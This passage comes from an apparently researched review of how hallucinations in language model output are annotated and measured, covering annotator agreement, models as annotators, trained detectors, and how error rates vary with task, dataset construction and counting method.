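Comparisons within a study are safer because the texts and annotators stay the same. In the second dataset that Alansari and colleagues used, kappa was 0.92 for whether an answer contained a hallucination, 0.86 for its broad type and 0.80 for its narrower type. These figures and the lower agreement on spans in RAGTruth suggest that people agree more on whether a text contains an error than on where it is or what type it is.

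### Errors that people wrote on purpose

*Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* (Mickus, Savelli and colleagues, 2026) compares annotator agreement on errors of different origins. Its dataset, SHEEP, contains 20,000 answers to questions about images, in Chinese, English, French and Italian. Three annotators marked each answer and labelled each error as an invention, a mischaracterisation, misread text, a miscount or "other".

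Models wrote 18,400 of the answers. Half of these were a random sample, and a judge model, Gemma 3, helped select the other half to cover more kinds of error. People wrote another 400 answers with deliberate mistakes, and the researchers translated these answers into the other three languages, bringing this group to 1,600. The same team annotated all three groups, so differences in agreement between the groups are more likely to come from the answers than from the annotators.

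| Krippendorff's alpha for | Random sample | Selected with a model's help | Written by people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whether the answer contains an error | 0.41 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| The type of error, where all agreed there was one | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.63 |

The first row uses a version of alpha that fixes chance agreement at 50%, so the different error rates in the three groups shouldn't distort it much. Its values mean that two annotators gave the same verdict on about 70% of the random answers and 78% of the human-written ones.

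Mickus and colleagues point out that agreement also varies a great deal between models and languages, and say that the increase for human-written answers falls within that variation. This is true of the size of the increase, but agreement was still higher on the human-written answers than on the models' answers for any model or language. Alpha for the presence of an error was 0.57 for the human-written answers, while for the models' answers it ranged from 0.30 to 0.50 across the five models and from 0.32 to 0.50 across the four languages.

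The likely reason is that the human-written errors are clearer. Writers were told to include one type of mistake per answer, keep the rest coherent, and make sure an annotator could find the mistake from the image without searching the web. Models don't follow such rules, so they may get several things wrong at once or add a claim that nobody could confirm from the image. The judge model also labelled 66% of the human-written answers correctly, compared with 46% to 57% of the model-written answers, depending on the model, though the mix of error types may explain part of that gap.

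In other respects the human-written answers were fairly similar to the models' answers. A simple text classifier could pick them out, but in English it could pick out answers by Gemma and Qwen about as easily. When the researchers scored ten models as error detectors, the scores on human-written answers correlated at 0.71 to 0.92 with the scores on each model's answers. The human-written answers therefore seem realistic enough for comparing detectors. They are a poor guide to how well people would agree about ordinary model output, for which the 0.41 from the random sample is a better estimate.

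### Where the disagreement comes from

Two annotators may disagree because they drew boundaries differently, one missed an error, they chose different categories, they used different evidence, or the text is ambiguous. Training could plausibly help with the first four causes, but the evidence is mostly indirect. None of these studies had trained and untrained people annotate the same texts.

Annotators can agree on the category of an error but disagree on which words to mark. In an example from SHEEP, a model asked what a black sheep is doing answered in French that it was grazing, and added that one could tell from its lowered head. One annotator marked four short stretches, including "brouter l'herbe" (grazing on the grass), another marked two longer ones, and the third marked the whole answer. All three used the category "invention", but the average IoU between pairs of annotators is only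 0.59.

The guidelines told annotators to mark the fewest characters that would need to change, and the annotators had practised on sample items. Mu-SHROOM gave a similar instruction, yet in over a fifth of the pairs that Belikova and Rykov compared, one person's marks lay inside the other's. Explaining the same rule again would probably not reduce disagreement much, but a stricter rule might, because the SHEEP guidelines told annotators to use their judgement and not to treat the rules as rigid.

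**Missed errors.** The best evidence that researchers can reduce disagreement is for cases where annotators overlooked an error. FaithBench's annotators first worked independently, and their agreement was sometimes as low as 0. They then discussed their differences and were encouraged to stand their ground if they were confident. Agreement rose considerably. Bao and colleagues conclude that even experienced professionals can miss hallucinations. Some annotators may have given way to a more persuasive colleague, so corrected oversights may not explain the whole rise.

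Most of these annotators were already specialists, which suggests that a second look helps in ways that expertise doesn't. The results from translation annotators who repeated their work after two months also suggest this, since most of their new marks didn't overlap with their earlier ones. Some may have changed their minds, but it seems more likely that they noticed different errors the second time. Workload could also matter, since each SHEEP annotator processed about 1,250 answers in a month, and some found nothing wrong with answers to which a writer had deliberately added a mistake.

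**Category choice.** HalluVerse25 isolates this cause fairly well because its annotators could see the planted change. Even after 45 minutes of training, their kappa was at most 0.81. In the later dataset, whose annotators also had a training session, kappa was higher for English and Arabic but lower for Turkish.

Some categories are hard to separate, even for annotators who know them well. In the SHEEP guidelines, writing "red bus" when no bus is visible is an example of an invention, and calling a van a "bus" is an example of a mischaracterisation. If the picture shows a red van, an annotator who reads "red bus" has to guess whether the model misdescribed the van or made up a bus. Annotators often confused these two categories. Merging them would remove the disagreement, but it would also remove a distinction that developers may want.

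Annotators can disagree because they use different evidence. Mu-SHROOM's annotators could search all of Wikipedia, so two of them might rely on different articles. HalluScoring avoided this by giving every annotator the same verified answer, which probably explains some of its very high agreement. Annotators also differ in background knowledge. In FaithBench's pilot, several passages used European sports terms that the annotators didn't know, and others contradicted themselves. Bao and colleagues removed these passages, which raises agreement but doesn't improve the annotators' skill.

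Expertise may improve agreement. In *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models* (2022), experts who judged whether dialogue replies were supported by a source reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.89, and crowd workers agreed less. The paper attributes the difference to the experts' stronger background in linguistics. But the crowd workers judged a separate, much larger sample, and the experts may also have been more careful or more familiar with the categories.

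Some disagreements come from real ambiguity. Even careful annotators can differ over whether "almost 3 hours" fairly describes 2 hours and 45 minutes. Researchers can settle such cases with a rule. Under the SHEEP guidelines, annotators mark "This is a beach in Thailand" if the photograph could show any tropical beach, but accept "This is a street in Paris" if the Eiffel Tower is in the background. The second rule is a convention about how much doubt to ignore, since the photograph could show the replica tower in Las Vegas.

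Training people in conventions like this can make their marks more alike, but untrained readers might still disagree. That may not matter to a company that needs its texts checked the same way every time. It is a problem if the annotations are supposed to show how many readers would object to a phrase, because the trained annotators will all give the answer in the guidelines.

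## Whether language models can do the annotation

Human annotators are slow and expensive, and they often disagree with each other, so researchers increasingly use language models to mark the errors. The model gets the same guidelines, source and text as a human annotator.

Language models annotate text cheaply and quickly, and they agree with crowdworkers about as well as crowdworkers agree with one another. However, a model may miss errors in a text for the same reasons that the model that wrote it made them. Models may also match people only on tasks where people are unreliable, in which case the agreement would be a poor reason to trust them.

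### Six models on three tasks

Kasner and colleagues compared six models with human annotators on three tasks: marking errors in 1,200 short texts written from data, such as weather forecasts and football reports; marking errors in 2,854 translations from English; and marking propaganda techniques in 100 news articles. The human annotators were qualified crowdworkers for the data texts, professional translators for the translations and experts for the news articles. The F1 scores in the table count only overlaps where the categories match.

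| Model | Data texts: F1 | Gamma | Translations: F1 | Gamma | Propaganda: F1 | Gamma |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| GPT-4o | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (70B) | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| o3-mini | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
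| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.20 |

These models date from 2024 and early 2025. On the data texts, o3-mini, Claude and Gemini mostly matched or exceeded the agreement between two crowdworkers, even though the scores look poor. On propaganda, no model reached the gamma of 0.31 that the experts had with one another before they settled their differences.

Part of the disagreement is about categories. If these don't have to match, o3-mini's F1 on the data texts rises from 0.33 to 0.46.

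Llama 3.3 and GPT-4o had the lowest F1 scores on the data texts, some of which they had written. They also ranked last on the propaganda articles, which people had written, so their low scores on the data texts are only weak evidence that models miss the kinds of errors they make themselves.

In a trial on 84 texts, Llama 3.3 had an F1 of 0.20 with the full guidelines and 0.11 without them. Adding five worked examples raised its F1 to 0.25 but lowered DeepSeek-R1's from 0.25 to 0.21.

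Crowdworkers cost about $500 per thousand outputs and took 129 seconds per output, while o3-mini cost $3.60 per thousand and took 22 seconds per output. At that price, a researcher could run several models on every text and still spend most of the budget paying people to check the results.

### How good the human marks were

The researchers then reviewed 216 of the models' annotations without knowing which model had made them. They judged 49.5% to be correct and another 9.2% partly correct. Models often found a real problem but chose the wrong category, or marked harmless rounding as an error. Sometimes they misread the data, for example by claiming that wind speeds were missing when the table contained them.

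The annotations judged correct had only 24% overlap with the human ones, or 51% if categories were ignored. The researchers therefore also reviewed 108 human annotations of the data texts and judged 45.3% of them correct.

The two percentages are only roughly comparable. Half of the model annotations came from the propaganda task, which was harder for the models, so the models' percentage on the data texts alone may be higher. The model sample also contained the same number of annotations from each category, which gives rare kinds of error as much weight as common ones. The seven reviewers divided the work, so there is no measure of their agreement.

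The 45.3% figure also understates the quality of the human annotations. Another 17 of the 108 identified a real problem but put it in the wrong category, and 4 were partly correct. The reviewers rejected 31 outright and couldn't decide about 7.

Even so, the result is a problem for using such labels as a standard. Suppose that 45% of the reference marks are right, and that these cover half of the real errors. Measured against these labels, a perfect annotator would have a recall of 0.45 and a precision of 0.5, and so an F1 of 0.47. A model may therefore annotate well despite a low F1, or badly despite matching a crowdworker's score.

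### Where models match translators

Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026), in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, tested four newer models on data annotated by professionals. The table gives F1 scores for translations from English into German and from Chinese into English. In every row except the second, two marks count as a match if they share at least one character.

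| What must match | Between people | Between models and people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any overlap | 0.51 | 0.39–0.44 |
| Shared characters | 0.43 | 0.27–0.39 |
| Major errors | 0.45 | 0.31–0.43 |
| Minor errors | 0.33 | 0.12–0.17 |
| Mistranslation | 0.37 | 0.32–0.37 |
| Punctuation | 0.28 | 0.02–0.06 |
| Untranslated text | 0.12 | 0 |
| Currency format | 0.04 | 0 |

People agreed only moderately, even under the most generous rule. The models came close to people on major errors and mistranslations but were much worse on minor errors, and both people and models did badly on rare categories. Three of the four models wrote little or no reasoning before answering, so these scores may understate what they can do.

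Almaghout and colleagues also compared overall quality scores across 44 combinations of language pair and type of text. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best of the four models, agreed with people significantly better than people agreed with one another in 8 combinations, and significantly worse in 20.

They warn that the better results don't prove a model can replace people. For translations from English into Hindi and Thai, agreement between two rounds of human annotation was near or below zero, while Gemini agreed much better with one round than with the other. If one round is careless, a model can beat the agreement between the two just by agreeing with the careful one. Models are therefore useful for finding bad annotation, but these results don't show that they are as good as a careful annotator.

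About 60% of the translations meant to be in Egyptian Arabic were in Modern Standard Arabic instead. The instructions required a score of zero for these, and human annotators followed them consistently, with an alpha above 0.90. The models had the same instructions but gave these translations high scores because they were otherwise accurate, and their agreement with the human annotators was negative.

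The choice of human annotators matters as much as the choice of model. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) compares several sets of marks on the same translations, including one by highly skilled professional translators. Human annotations from a standard translation competition covered only 21% of the errors these translators marked. Two automatic systems, one of them based on GPT-4o, covered 33% to 44%, and a more careful group of human annotators covered 52%. But coverage doesn't penalise unnecessary marks, so a system that marks too much can still score well.

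### Trained detectors and prompted models

Researchers can also fine-tune a detector, which means training an existing model further on examples of marked errors. *SHAM-Bench* (October 2026) compares such detectors with prompted models on 6,461 texts from six datasets. The table gives F1 scores for the detectors that mark spans.

| Detector | Average of six tasks | RAGTruth summaries | FaithBench summaries | Mu-SHROOM answers |
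| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RAGTruth detector | 0.518 | 0.835 | 0.323 | 0.435 |
| LettuceDetect | 0.482 | 0.695 | 0.307 | 0.463 |
| FAVA | 0.381 | 0.761 | 0.310 | 0.463 |
| PsiloQA | 0.239 | 0.053 | 0.225 | 0.556 |
| GPT-5-mini, prompted with reasoning | 0.498 | 0.541 | 0.387 | 0.642 |

The first two detectors were trained on RAGTruth's human annotations. The RAGTruth detector scores highest on new texts from that dataset, but its score on summaries falls from 0.835 to 0.323 when the summaries come from FaithBench. Its first place overall depends on the mix of tasks, because two of the six use only RAGTruth data and a third uses some. On the three tasks without RAGTruth data, it averages 0.37, compared with 0.45 for GPT-5-mini.

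Fine-tuned detectors seem to learn how common errors are as well as what they look like. The RAGTruth detector was trained on summaries with few errors, so it marks too little text in other datasets. The PsiloQA detector marks too much, since 96% of its training examples contained errors. Detectors generally do better on test sets built by their own developers, but FAVA scored only 0.235 on its developers' test set.

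Reasoning raised the average F1 of all three prompted models, from 0.425 to 0.498 for GPT-5-mini and from 0.298 to 0.442 for Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model. Qwen improved mainly by marking fewer correct texts as wrong. In the researchers' detailed results, however, Qwen did slightly worse with reasoning on biographies and translations, and the third model, OLMo 3, did worse on answers written from supplied passages. The researchers nevertheless describe the benefit as holding for every model and task.

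### Spans the model missed

GPT-5-mini entirely missed about a quarter of the reference spans, 2,524 in all. The SHAM-Bench researchers used GPT-5.4, a larger model from the same company, to explain the misses. It classified 64% as human labelling errors and most of the rest as overgeneralisations (14%), unsupported details (11%) or claims attributed to the wrong person or thing (7%).

If the 64% is right, about one in six reference spans is a mistake, which is plausible given Kasner and colleagues' review. But GPT-5.4 would produce the same result if it missed the same errors as GPT-5-mini, because it would then judge the annotator's correct marks to be mistakes. For some datasets, the benchmark also supplied evidence retrieved by GPT-5, so a mark that was reasonable given the annotator's evidence could look wrong given the model's. The researchers call the percentages approximate because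 no expert checked them.

There is good evidence that models share errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), models judged other models' answers to test questions. A judge would accept a wrong answer if it had given the same one itself, so it overrated models weaker than itself, especially those from its own provider. Similarly, in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), two kinds of automatic judge graded against a list of criteria and agreed with each other more than with the human labels. Shared training may explain this, but so may unwritten conventions that the human graders followed.

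Shared blind spots limit how much a second model can add. Two annotators that each miss 20% of errors will both miss only 4% if their misses are independent, but 20% if they miss exactly the same errors. In that case, their perfect agreement doesn't show that they caught every error.

People can instead check the labels that models disagree with. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash on two sets of news summaries with expert labels. Two people then reviewed 141 summaries where at least one model disagreed with the label. When both models disagreed with the label, the reviewers sided with the models in 71% of cases in one dataset and 87% in the other.

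These figures probably make the models look better than they are. The reviewers were two of the study's authors, and they saw the models' reasons before deciding. If the reviewers still disagreed after discussion, a majority vote of five labels, two of them from the models, decided the case. When both models gave the same label, one reviewer's agreement was enough for a majority.

The result also depends on whether the models added an error or rejected one. When both models marked an error that was absent from the label, the reviewers agreed with them in 43 of 44 cases. When both accepted a summary that was labelled wrong, the reviewers agreed with them in only 27 of 40. Confirming an error that someone has pointed out is easier than establishing that a summary has none. These results suggest that models are better at adding errors to human annotations than at removing them.

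### Errors planted on purpose

Researchers can also avoid unreliable labels by planting the errors themselves, so that they know where the errors are. In *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had language models alter details in Wikipedia passages and factual answers in Chinese and English. They then tested 14 models on a balanced selection of true and altered texts. The models had to rely on their own knowledge, and could answer "uncertain" for half a point.

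| Model | Accuracy, Chinese | Accuracy, English | Span F1, Chinese | Span F1, English |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84% | 85% | 70% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 78% | 82% | 60% | 60% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 69% | 72% | 49% | 47% |
| GPT-5.4 | 63% | 71% | 39% | 43% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53% | 55% | 17% | 24% |

Guessing would give an accuracy of about 50%, so the weakest model could hardly tell true texts from altered ones. All the models were worse at finding the altered words than at judging the whole text. The span scores can't be compared with those in SHAM-Bench, because another model decided whether two spans matched.

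Some of the low scores reflect caution. In a separate test with English descriptions of things that don't exist, Gemini 3.1 Pro had a recall of only 53%, although it never accepted an invented thing as real. It answered "uncertain" for 93% of the descriptions, which earned half a point each, and called the rest false. An annotator with a "not checkable" category would have answered much the same way.

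Records of agents, which are models that plan steps and use tools, were harder. For example, the models had to notice when an agent had misreported a tool's result. The best accuracy was 65% in Chinese and 72% in English. On the factual texts, reasoning helped the five Qwen3 models tested with and without it, and web search generally helped them more. Fine-tuning helped on texts similar to the training data, but performance fell on outside tests of English text and agents, much as it did for the trained detectors in SHAM-Bench.

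The study has no human baseline, so it doesn't show whether people would have done better. Planted errors may also be clearer than natural ones, as the human-written mistakes in SHEEP seemed to be. But Qiu and colleagues report that models that did well on their benchmark also tended to do well on natural errors. That supports using the benchmark to rank models, but not to predict how many errors a model will find in ordinary text.

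### Whether the model had the right instructions

Some apparent failures of language models as annotators come from the instructions they are given. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, as judges of 900 short answers. Each question came with a short reference answer, so a judge looking for unsupported content would reject an answer that added a true detail missing from the reference.

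One person labelled all 900 answers for factual correctness, and a second person labelled 300 of them, agreeing with the first at a kappa of 0.81. The automatic judges agreed with the first annotator substantially less than the second annotator did. But prompting the judges to assess factual correctness instead of support from the reference improved agreement and reduced false alarms for most combinations of judge and answering model.

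This is one of the better tests of the sceptics' claim because the human labels were fairly reliable and the models still fell short of them. However, it only covers verdicts on whole answers, which people agree on more easily than labels for individual spans.

### What would settle the matter

A fair test needs better labels than a single round of human annotation provides. *Beyond Majority Vote* (Cecil and Freedman, 2026) came closest, using chatbot answers to medical questions. Medical professionals, students and AI researchers first judged each section of an answer. GPT-5 then judged the same sections, and medical experts and professional fact-checkers reviewed 834 of them, mostly where there was disagreement.

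| Tested against | Annotator | Precision | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Labels including medical experts' decisions | One first-round annotator | 87% | 21% |
| | GPT-5 | 90% | 71% |
| Labels including fact-checkers' decisions | One first-round annotator | 75% | 20% |
| | GPT-5 | 90% | 80% |

Before the review, the first-round annotators unanimously agreed on an error in only six sections. Measured against those unanimous labels, GPT-5 had a precision of 2%, so it would have seemed useless to anyone who relied on them. Models that do well where people are unreliable may therefore be finding errors that people miss.

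The comparison is still biased towards GPT-5. Its suggestions helped decide which sections the experts saw, and the experts read its comments before giving a final verdict. An error that neither GPT-5 nor any annotator noticed would almost never enter the labels. The experts and fact-checkers also accepted some types of fault, such as missing information, that the first annotators were not told to count. New runs of GPT-5 and a Gemini model, which had not contributed suggestions, did less well, but their recall was still far above a single annotator's.

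Expert review didn't remove disagreement either. When two medical experts reviewed the same section, they gave the same verdict 81% of the time. Alpha was only 0.05, because the experts judged nearly all of these sections to be wrong, so they would often have agreed by chance.

A stronger test would collect suspected errors from several people and from models made by different companies. Experts would judge each one without knowing who suggested it, and would record a verdict before reading anyone's reasons. They would also check a random sample of passages that nobody marked, to estimate how many errors people and models both miss. The models under test should not have suggested any of the errors, and new human annotators should be scored against the same labels. Reporting the results by category would show whether models still fail on minor and rare errors. Cases where the experts disagree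 should be reported separately.

Many researchers combine models with human annotators. Peisakhovsky and colleagues told a model to suggest as many errors as possible and had people reject the false ones. Two people checked 150 of the same examples and agreed with a kappa of 0.73. This approach seems to suit models, which often mark too much. *LEMON* (2026) checked a sample of a model's span labels and found that most were genuine errors, that unnecessary marks were the main fault, and that clear misses were rare. But people who review only a model's suggestions won't find the errors it missed, so someone still has to read some of the texts without the suggestions.

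## How error rates vary with the task

An error rate depends on whether it is calculated per answer, per claim or per word. Suppose a model writes 100 answers, each with 150 words and ten claims. Thirty answers contain one error each, and every error takes up five words of a single claim.

| Rate | Calculation | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Response error rate | 30 of 100 answers | 30% |
| Claim error rate | 30 of 1,000 claims | 3% |
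| Word error rate | 150 of 15,000 words | 1% |

A paper that reports 30% and a paper that reports 1% may therefore have found the same number of errors. The response error rate also depends on how the errors are spread across answers. If all thirty errors were in three answers, this rate would drop to 3% and the other two rates would stay the same.

Response error rates rise with length even if the model is equally accurate on each claim. If each claim has an independent 3% chance of being wrong, 6% of answers with two claims will contain an error, compared with 26% of answers with ten claims and 46% of answers with twenty. A low error rate per sentence can therefore mean a much higher rate per document. Asgari and colleagues found a hallucination rate of 1.47% per sentence in medical notes, which amounts to about 0.4 hallucinations per note because the notes averaged 29 sentences.

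### Three tasks under one scheme

*RAGTruth* provides the cleanest early comparison of error rates between tasks, because six models performed the same three tasks and annotators marked all the responses with the same categories. The models date from 2023, so the rates themselves are out of date.

The inputs were 989 everyday questions with three retrieved passages each, 943 news articles to summarise, and 1,033 records of restaurants and nightlife businesses from the review site Yelp. For each business, the models had to write an overview from a few data fields and up to three customer reviews. The dataset contains six responses to each input, for a total of 17,790.

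The scheme separates conflicts with the source from "baseless information", meaning unsupported additions, and divides each into evident and subtle cases, making four categories.

| Category | Source | Response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Evident conflict | The record lists reservations as "false" | The restaurant "takes reservations" |
| Subtle conflict | A reviewer had trouble finding a table because the place is always crowded | The restaurant is "located in a crowded area" |
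| Evident baseless information | The record lists takeout | Customers can enjoy "takeout and delivery options" |
| Subtle baseless information | A recipe says to stir in onions | Stir in "cooked onions" |

The annotators had degrees in English, communications or a related field, and earned $25 an hour. They saw each source on one page with all six responses. Two annotators marked each response independently, and a third review followed if their marks differed considerably.

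The annotators also attached extra labels to two disputed kinds of span. One label is for additions that may be true, such as a claim that a restaurant accepts credit cards when the record doesn't mention them. The other is for errors caused by empty fields. When the Wi-Fi field was empty, for example, some models wrote that the restaurant had no Wi-Fi. The annotators counted this as baseless information because they took an empty field to mean "unknown".

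The table gives response error rates, calculated from the published counts, and the number of marked spans per hundred words.

| Model | Questions: responses | Per 100 words | Data-to-text: responses | Per 100 words | Summaries: responses | Per 100 words |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 8% | 0.12 | 26% | 0.18 | 6% | 0.05 |
| GPT-4 | 4–5% | 0.06 | 28% | 0.27 | 8% | 0.08 |
| Llama 2 7B | 52% | 0.59 | 86% | 1.27 | 46% | 0.58 |
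| Llama 2 13B | 40% | 0.48 | 95% | 1.53 | 31% | 0.41 |
| Llama 2 70B | 32% | 0.40 | 84% | 1.15 | 22% | 0.26 |
| Mistral 7B | 38% | 0.59 | 93% | 1.51 | 65% | 0.86 |

(GPT-4 has a range because the published count of its wrong answers to questions is 48, but the totals imply 42.)

For the six models together, the response error rate was 69% for data-to-text, 29% for questions and 30% for summaries. Every model did worst on data-to-text by both measures. The researchers attribute many of these errors to inconsistent handling of the structured data, especially times and attributes. Although the combined rates for questions and summaries were close, all three Llama models made errors in a larger share of their answers than of their summaries, while Mistral did much worse on summaries.

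Error rates also varied with the length of the source in the summarization task. The models made 0.29 errors per summary for the shortest third of the news articles and 0.44 for the longest third. This may be why they did slightly better on recent news than on older articles, which were longer on average. Source length made almost no difference in the other two tasks.

### Counting the marked words

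*SHAM-Bench* gives word error rates for nine sets of texts from six datasets, including RAGTruth's test set. Another of the datasets, HalluEntity, consists of biographies generated by GPT-3.5, with labels for the names and other entities in them. A third, a 2021 dataset by Zhou and colleagues, contains translations, as well as summaries from the four systems that Maynez and colleagues had studied.

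| Task | Dataset | Texts | Average words | Word error rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answers from supplied passages | RAGTruth | 875 | 132 | 4.1% |
| Data-to-text | RAGTruth | 900 | 182 | 4.0% |
| Summaries | RAGTruth | 900 | 124 | 3.0% |
| Summaries | FaithBench | 745 | 101 | 15.4% |
| Summaries | Zhou and colleagues | 1,995 | 21 | 46.6% |
| Translations | Zhou and colleagues | 479 | 28 | 13.6% |
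| Answers without a source | FAVA | 261 | 278 | 14.2% |
| Answers without a source | Mu-SHROOM, English | 154 | 46 | 32.6% |
| Biographies | HalluEntity | 152 | 182 | 22.7% |

The first two rows are surprising because RAGTruth's response error rate for data-to-text was more than twice the rate for questions. The length of the errors seems to explain this. Data-to-text responses had about three times as many marked spans as answers to questions, but if the test set is typical of the whole dataset, the average span was about 5 words long in data-to-text and 14 in answers. A wrong attribute of a restaurant takes only a few words, while an answer may add a whole unsupported sentence. Annotators may also have marked more words than were wrong. In one answer about ultrasound scans, they marked all eleven words of "between 20 and 32 weeks of pregnancy for the best pictures", although only the range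 of weeks conflicted with the passage.

Summaries have word error rates from 3% to 47%, although the task is nominally the same. Several things changed at once between these datasets:

- **The models.** Zhou and colleagues' one-sentence summaries come from systems that predate today's language models, and one invented detail could take up a large part of such a short text.
- **The choice of texts.** The FaithBench researchers deliberately chose difficult passages.
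- **The guidelines.** SHAM-Bench counts all of FaithBench's marked spans as errors, including the benign and questionable ones.

The three RAGTruth rows have the same models and guidelines, and their rates differ by only about one percentage point. Most of the range of error rates for summaries therefore can't be due to summarisation itself.

The 23% for biographies is harder to interpret because the biographies come from one model and no other task in the table uses the same labels. The texts written without a source all have high error rates, and models plausibly make more errors when they write from memory. But the Mu-SHROOM organisers had picked answers that seemed to contain hallucinations, and FAVA's annotators also marked opinions and unverifiable statements. The table can't show how much of the difference is due to these choices.

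The averaging method also has a large effect. For each task, SHAM-Bench calculates the share of wrong words in each text and then averages the shares, so a 20-word summary counts as much as a 280-word answer. This gives 29% for all summaries. Dividing all the marked words by all the words gives 15%, because the short summaries with the most errors then carry less weight. The same change raises the rate for RAGTruth's answers to questions from 4.1% to 5.4%, above the rate for data-to-text. The published rate for the whole benchmark, 10.8%, comes from pooling the words. Averaging the texts' shares instead would give about 21%.

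### Natural, induced and planted errors

How researchers obtained the errors can matter more than any of these calculations. Belikova and Rykov divide datasets into natural, semi-natural and synthetic.

A natural error is one a model makes on an ordinary request, such as writing that Monday will be dry when the weather table it was given shows rain. A researcher could induce an error by deleting the rain data and asking for Monday's forecast, or plant one by changing "rainy" to "dry" in a correct forecast.

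Induced errors are still the model's own, but their frequency depends on how hard the researchers made the task. PsiloQA, for example, withheld the passages a model needed to answer the questions. Its error rate shows how often models guess when they lack information, but gives little indication of how often they lack it in normal use. When researchers plant the errors themselves, the error rate is the share of texts they chose to alter.

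Estimating how often a model makes errors in a task requires natural errors and a sample that represents the task. The samples in FaithBench and Mu-SHROOM do not represent their tasks. Descriptions of datasets as natural or synthetic also need checking. Belikova and Rykov list FAVA's test set as synthetic, but Mishra and colleagues' annotators marked errors in unaltered model responses. The synthetic errors were in the detector's training data.

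*ToolHACE* (Ivanov, Pletenev and colleagues, 2026) used both planted and natural errors to study answers based on tool results. In this task, a model calls a tool such as a weather service and then writes a reply from the data it gets back. The reply can contradict the data, add something unsupported, or omit something the user asked for. A "missing tool" category also covers replies that mention an action no available tool can perform, for example by offering to book a restaurant when the only tool provides weather data.

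The test set has 11,606 replies, and 55% of them contain an error. The researchers created most of these errors by editing the replies or the tool data, so this figure doesn't measure how often models misreport tool results. The editing also left patterns that natural errors wouldn't have. Before the researchers rewrote the endings, 99% of the "missing tool" examples ended with a sentence beginning "Would you like", so a detector could have recognised them without reading the tool data.

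To find natural errors, Ivanov and colleagues had four open models write 9,163 new replies. Two other language models judged them, and GPT-4o reviewed the replies that both rejected and 15% of those they disagreed on. The final count was 2,155 replies with errors, or 24% of the total, but this estimate is doubtful because most of the disagreements had no further review and no person checked the verdicts.

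| Type of error | Share of planted errors | Share of natural errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unsupported addition | 35% | 30% |
| Missing tool | 32% | 23% |
| Omission | 22% | 33% |
| Contradiction | 11% | 14% |

Omissions are the most common natural error but only the third most common planted one, although Ivanov and colleagues describe the two distributions as closely aligned. The "missing tool" row also uses two definitions. For planted errors, the category means an unavailable action, but the instructions for judging natural replies defined it as factual content without support in the tool data. Some of the natural replies labelled "missing tool" would have counted as unsupported additions under the original definition.

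### Writing from fresh data

Another data-to-text study shows how much error rates for one task can differ between annotation schemes. In *Beyond Traditional Benchmarks*, Kasner and Dušek (2024) had four models each write texts from 500 sets of data. The texts were weather forecasts, phone descriptions, ice hockey reports, captions for health charts, and descriptions of people and things from Wikidata, an online database. Kasner and Dušek downloaded the data between November 2023 and January 2024, so the models were unlikely to have seen it in training. One hundred crowdworkers each annotated 20 of the 2,000 texts, and GPT-4 separately annotated all of them.

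| Model | Response error rate, crowdworkers | Response error rate, GPT-4 | Errors per text, crowdworkers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 7B | 86% | 94% | 3.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 81% | 93% | 3.9 |
| Zephyr 7B | 76% | 89% | 2.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 61% | 76% | 1.4 |

These rates include an "other" category for style, grammar and repetition, so the rates for semantic errors alone would be somewhat lower.

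The crowdworkers marked 21% of all words as wrong, about five times the share in RAGTruth's data-to-text responses. The response error rates don't show the same gap. Compared with RAGTruth, the rate is the same for Llama 2 7B (86%), lower for Mistral (81% against 93%) and more than twice as high for GPT-3.5 (61% against 26%). The studies used slightly different versions of the models, but that can hardly explain differences in opposite directions. They also used different data, instructions and annotators.

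The crowdworkers' marks may also be unreliable, like those that Kasner and colleagues later reviewed. In the 2024 study, GPT-4 marked 22% of the words, almost the same share as the crowdworkers, but the two gave the same error category to only 6% of the words.

How the data is prepared can also affect the error rate. In early trials, the models guessed missing units, which is risky for wind speeds because they could be in kilometres per hour or metres per second. Kasner and Dušek added the units and removed irrelevant fields before the main test. The same models would probably have made more errors with the raw data. According to *Finding Errors in LLM Outputs*, a set of slides from the researchers' institute, ÚFAL, results are better with newer models and worse in languages other than English.

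### Conversations with real users

Test questions tend to be tidier than the questions people actually ask. *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher, 2025) therefore used 400 conversations from a collection of one million that people had with 25 models between April and August 2023. Each conversation had two questions and two responses. Annotators found hallucinations in 251 of the 800 responses (31.4%) and in 41% of the conversations.

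The annotators labelled whole responses, so there is no word-level error rate. They also defined hallucination broadly. When a user asked how to make amphetamines and the model described what amphetamine is, they labelled the response a hallucination because it didn't answer the question, though many people would call it an evasion. Of the 251 cases, 85 were conflicts with the user's request like this one, 157 were conflicts with known facts, and nine were contradictions within the conversation, including inconsistent steps in a calculation. If only factual conflicts counted, the rate would be about 20%.

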